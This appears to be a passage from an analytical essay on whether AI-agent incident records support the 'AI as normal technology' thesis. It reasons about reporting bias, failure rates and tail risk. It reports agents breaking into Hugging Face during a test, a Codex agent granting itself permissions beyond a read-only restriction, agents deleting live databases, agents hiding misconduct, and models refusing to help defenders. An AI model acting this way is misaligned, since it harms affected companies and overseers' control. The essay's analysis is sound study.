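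A ratio of 1 means the count should not change anyone's mind, however alarming it looks. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is a normal technology and that people are losing control of it. She gives a fivefold rise in incidents an 80% chance under the first view and a 90% chance under the second. The ratio is then about 0.89, and her confidence that AI is a normal technology should fall from 50% to 47%.

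People often notice that their own view predicted the incident count but forget to ask whether the other view predicted it too.

### Do rising counts refute the thesis?

A rising incident count is evidence that agents have become more dangerous only if use and the probability of reporting stayed roughly constant, or if both grew by known amounts. Neither is currently true for agents.

Suppose that in one year the use of agents triples and the probability that a failure is reported doubles. The incident count would then rise to 4.2 times its earlier level if the failure rate fell by 30%, and to nine times if the failure rate rose by 50%. Since the count rises on either view, we can't tell from a rise alone which view is right.

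The size of the rise could distinguish them, but only if we know how much use and reporting have grown. The Loss of Control Observatory did not have those figures for the 4.9-fold rise it reported.

Attention is likely to grow whether or not AI is a normal technology. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Lawfare argued that the framing of the breach had turned it into a product demonstration for OpenAI, but rejected the idea that the company had staged it. The article uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims without question and so helps advertise its products.

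In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, doubts that any advantage to OpenAI outweighs the risk of having a model it can't control. Newton is probably right about OpenAI's overall interests. But once such a breach is public, both the critics and the company have reasons to talk about how capable the agents were, while nobody has a similar reason to publicise a billing bug.

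Rapid growth in use would not necessarily contradict the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion, but they accept that many people can try a technology quickly while it changes little of their work. The Observatory's cases also come mostly from software developers. A better test would be how quickly companies give agents authority over consequential tasks, which incident counts do not measure.

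Supporters of the thesis can also misuse this argument. If they attribute every rise in incident counts to wider use and more attention, they should be willing to say what properly measured failure rate would change their minds.

### Harm that grew while its rate fell

Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimates concern chatbots rather than agents, but they show how far a count can differ from a rate. The estimated totals changed much less than the number of database entries did.

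| US estimates | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Of these, conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

To estimate the number of conversations, the researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed about 18% were American, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's October 2025 figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

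The estimate of the harmful share is based on OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The share of responses considered undesirable was set at 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. All of the estimated improvement therefore comes from the last five months of 2025.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure held throughout both years and for every chatbot.
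- Other companies' chatbots responded as well or as badly as ChatGPT, and improved at the same time.
- OpenAI's ratings, which came from "challenging" conversations, represent all the relevant ones.
- People used the default model.
- Each user with such conversations in a given week counts as one conversation.

If the 0.15% figure is wrong, the number of harmful conversations changes in the same proportion as the total, so the harmful share stays the same. The assumption about other companies matters more. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the harmful share would have been about 42% and the total about 5.1 million, but the rate would still have fallen.

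Mengesha and colleagues' model gives 59% weight to a falling rate, 10% to a rising rate and 32% to no clear classification. It may be too cautious because it treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations and the total from the same user figures. But all of the estimates depend on OpenAI grading itself.

Someone who looked only at the rate might overlook about 1.6 million additional harmful conversations. The falling rate also gives little support to the normal-technology thesis, because both Narayanan and Kapoor and most people who worry about losing control of much more capable systems would expect a company to fix a visible fault like this one.

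### Does the lack of catastrophes confirm it?

This inference depends on the assumption that a catastrophe would have become public. That is reasonable for a sudden disaster with many victims, but much less so for a near miss. For example, OpenAI's agents used a public German wiki for about two months before the public heard of it. The lack of known catastrophes is therefore stronger evidence that none occurred than the lack of known near misses is.

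Treating the absence of a catastrophe as strong evidence for the normal-technology thesis also requires that the rival view made one likely by now. Suppose that people who fear a loss of control put the chance of a catastrophe from present systems at 2% a year, while supporters of the thesis put it near zero. Three years without a catastrophe had a 94% chance on the first view and almost 100% on the second. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the thesis should therefore end with about 51.5%.

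A bolder forecast would be easier to refute. If someone had predicted a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, three quiet years would have had a probability of only 12.5% under that forecast, and confidence in the thesis should rise from 50% to 89%. The lack of catastrophes is therefore good evidence against predictions of imminent disaster, but it doesn't help much in judging systems that do not yet exist.

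A mild first incident is similarly weak evidence that the danger is small. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort in how little damage the attack did. Alexander compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who takes heart because the first symptom is only a cough. He argues that a mild first case shows the danger is real, and that people already have other ways to judge how bad it can get.

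His comparison works because doctors have seen many cancers and know that they tend to grow, but nobody has followed many AI systems from a first break-in to a disaster. The mild outcome would be somewhat surprising if most such attacks were devastating, so it is evidence that they aren't, though a single case is weak evidence.

Alexander also expects a truly superintelligent system to avoid giving humans a useful warning. On that assumption, a record with few warnings would not be reassuring. It would not support his fears either, because supporters of the normal-technology thesis also expect such a record.

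### Does a majority of ordinary errors confirm it?

Anyone who argues from the mix of failures in the record assumes that competence and disposition failures are about equally likely to become public. That assumption is doubtful, and the bias could run in either direction. A confession can draw extra attention to a failure, but an agent that hides its misconduct well may never appear in the record.

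Even if a perfect audit found that most failures were ordinary mistakes, such as billing bugs, the result would barely favour either side. People who fear that future systems will escape control would also expect new and complicated software to make mostly ordinary mistakes. The trends in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions are no easier to interpret, because failures per message fell while broken constraints became a larger share of those failures.

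Supporters could instead make a narrower claim, that backups, limited permissions and better testing would prevent much of the damage agents do now. The individual cases support this claim well. But many people who reject the thesis recommend the same precautions, and a precaution that stops a confused agent today might not stop a much more capable one trying to get around it.

Looking at ordinary errors would also miss some of the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously. If AI is a normal technology, they write, the greater dangers include inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, which arise from people using AI for their own ends. An AI system could contribute to all of these while working as its owner intended.

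### Does one clear case of defiance refute it?

This inference requires the least evidence from the record. One genuine case is enough if investigators have identified its cause correctly, however many other cases went unreported. The Codex agent that noted its read-only restriction and then gave itself more permissions may be such a case, and so may Claude Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's reruns.

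Still, neither would refute the thesis, because Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that such things happen. They wrote in 2025 that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour, and called deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They also treat an agent escaping and copying itself as a misalignment risk. They regard *catastrophic* misalignment as speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

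The incidents cast some doubt on two of the more specific claims in "AI as Normal Technology." One is that an AI system has to perform well in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. The paper's example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face attack. According to a company statement that Alexander quotes, it deactivated the internal prototype involved and cut off researchers' access to it. But the attack happened during a test, the stage that was supposed to reveal bad behaviour safely. Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane had agents that could reach live databases but had not shown that they could handle that access. We can't tell from the record how many other owners are equally trusting, but even a few such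 cases show that people do not always require the proof that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The other claim is that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, supports it in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, and that talk of autonomous models with their own intentions conveniently absolves OpenAI of responsibility.

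"Perfectly" is probably too strong. OpenAI says its models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which basic practice would not have removed. Basic practice could have limited what the agents did next, though, and staff did dismiss an alert in June. Khlaaf's argument is better evidence that control was possible than that companies will exercise it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main means of keeping AI under control, with help from regulation. If a leading laboratory neglected basic precautions, those forces were either too weak or slow to take effect.

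Some readers similarly told Newton that agents have no agency and so pose no special worry. He answers that a laboratory can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. A victim of such an attack would also have little reason to care, at first, whether the attacker had real intentions.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) also makes the attack sound ordinary, but for nearly the opposite reason to Khlaaf's. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that complex systems produce some accidents even when managed flawlessly. If Perrow's theory fits the Hugging Face case, good engineering could not have ruled the attack out. By "normal", Perrow meant inevitable rather than manageable, and he thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies for that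 reason.

### What public cases can establish

Reporting bias does far more damage to some claims than to others.

| Claim | What it requires | Can public cases support it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes behave in a certain way | One genuine case with a well-established cause | Yes |
| This behaviour makes up a certain share of failures | Equal reporting probabilities, or known differences between them | No |
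| It happens at a certain rate | The number of failures, including unreported ones, and the amount of use | No |
| It is becoming more common per use | Known changes in use and reporting | No |

The first row is useful because a single case can disprove a claim that something has never happened. Before the Hugging Face attack, someone could still say that no AI agent had broken into another company outside a story or a staged test. The attack disproved that claim, and missing data about other agents cannot change that. But we can learn almost nothing from this one case about how many future sessions will end in a break-in.

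### When rare failures do most of the harm

Correcting the bias in the record would not by itself vindicate the thesis. Suppose a thorough audit found that only one agent failure in a thousand was a disposition failure, far fewer than the headlines suggest. The rare kind could still cause most of the expected harm, because

expected harm = number of failures × average damage per failure

In a hypothetical year, agents commit a million competence failures and 1,000 disposition failures. The competence failures cost $200 each on average. Most of the disposition failures cost $10,000, but each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing $1 billion.

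| Kind of failure | Number | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1,000,000 | $200 million |
| Disposition, ordinary damage | about 999 | $10 million |
| Disposition, extreme damage | 1 on average | $1 billion |

In this example, disposition failures make up 0.1% of all failures but more than 80% of the expected harm. More than a third of years would have no billion-dollar loss, and the record for those years would look reassuring.

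The conclusion depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand chance, which I made up for nobody in particular and no audit could easily check.

If the chance were one in 100,000 instead, the expected harm from disposition failures would fall to about $20 million a year, roughly 9% of the total. An extreme loss would then occur about once a century, so an auditor could hardly tell the two cases apart by counting past losses. A low share of disposition failures is therefore compatible with a large danger, but this is not a reason to think the danger is large.

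Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. That is a fair criticism of presenting such a number as a measurement, but without a number, nobody can say that the extreme losses are negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their forecast as the median outcome, and a median forecast can be correct even if most of the expected harm comes from far worse outcomes.

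Trout and colleagues worry about such losses from an insurer's point of view. They expect insurance to help society adapt to AI much as it helped with electricity, when insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. But they see signs that extreme losses are becoming more likely. Agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. Three companies also provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many customers at once. They recommend special institutions and government backing for the worst risks, including loss of control.

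The worst case in a growing collection of incidents tends to become more severe even if nothing else changes. If one failure in 10,000 is severe, a collection of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a severe one, while a collection of 100,000 almost certainly contains one. The progression they note in the worst incidents, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The dependence on three companies is a better reason for concern because it does not rely on which incidents became public.

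### Do repairs after incidents support the thesis?

Replit separated its databases after Lemkin's loss, and Railway extended its deletion delay after Crane's. Supporters of the thesis could reasonably cite these repairs, since they expect people to learn from failures and improve their controls. But outsiders mostly see repairs that follow publicity. If embarrassment prompts companies to act, they may not fix the problems behind failures that stay private.

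People who fear a loss of control also usually expect companies to patch today's agents successfully, but they doubt that patching will keep working as agents become more capable. A repair would be stronger evidence for the normal-technology thesis if other companies adopted it. Replit's repair did not prevent the PocketOS deletion nine months later, which involved a different agent and a different provider.

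The Foundation for American Innovation's main example of successful learning is the Morris worm. In November 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Volunteers improvised a defence, and the Computer Emergency Response Team was officially announced five weeks later, starting with four part-time workers. Cooperation between such teams took much longer to build. Large parts of the world still had none when the Melissa virus struck in 1999, and the foundation dates the completion of the work to 2005.

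The history supports both the expectation that institutions respond to accidents and the worry that they respond slowly. But it is only one example, and the foundation chose it because the accident led to change. People are less likely to remember accidents from which nobody learned anything.

The early response to the Hugging Face attack was mixed. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools, but Platformer's Newton sees it mostly as a lobbying effort for open models. The leading American models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the attack, so it used a Chinese open model. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restrictions on AI could deprive defenders of useful tools, and the refusal supports that warning. The open model's success is less impressive because, as Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten, it analysed the attack only after the attackers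 had got what they wanted.

The evidence would be more convincing if the same kind of failure became less frequent per session across many companies, including those that had never suffered it, while agents gained wider access. Resilience in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense also requires sustained public investment. In May 2026 they warned that if governments neglect it, they may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures, such as trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI.
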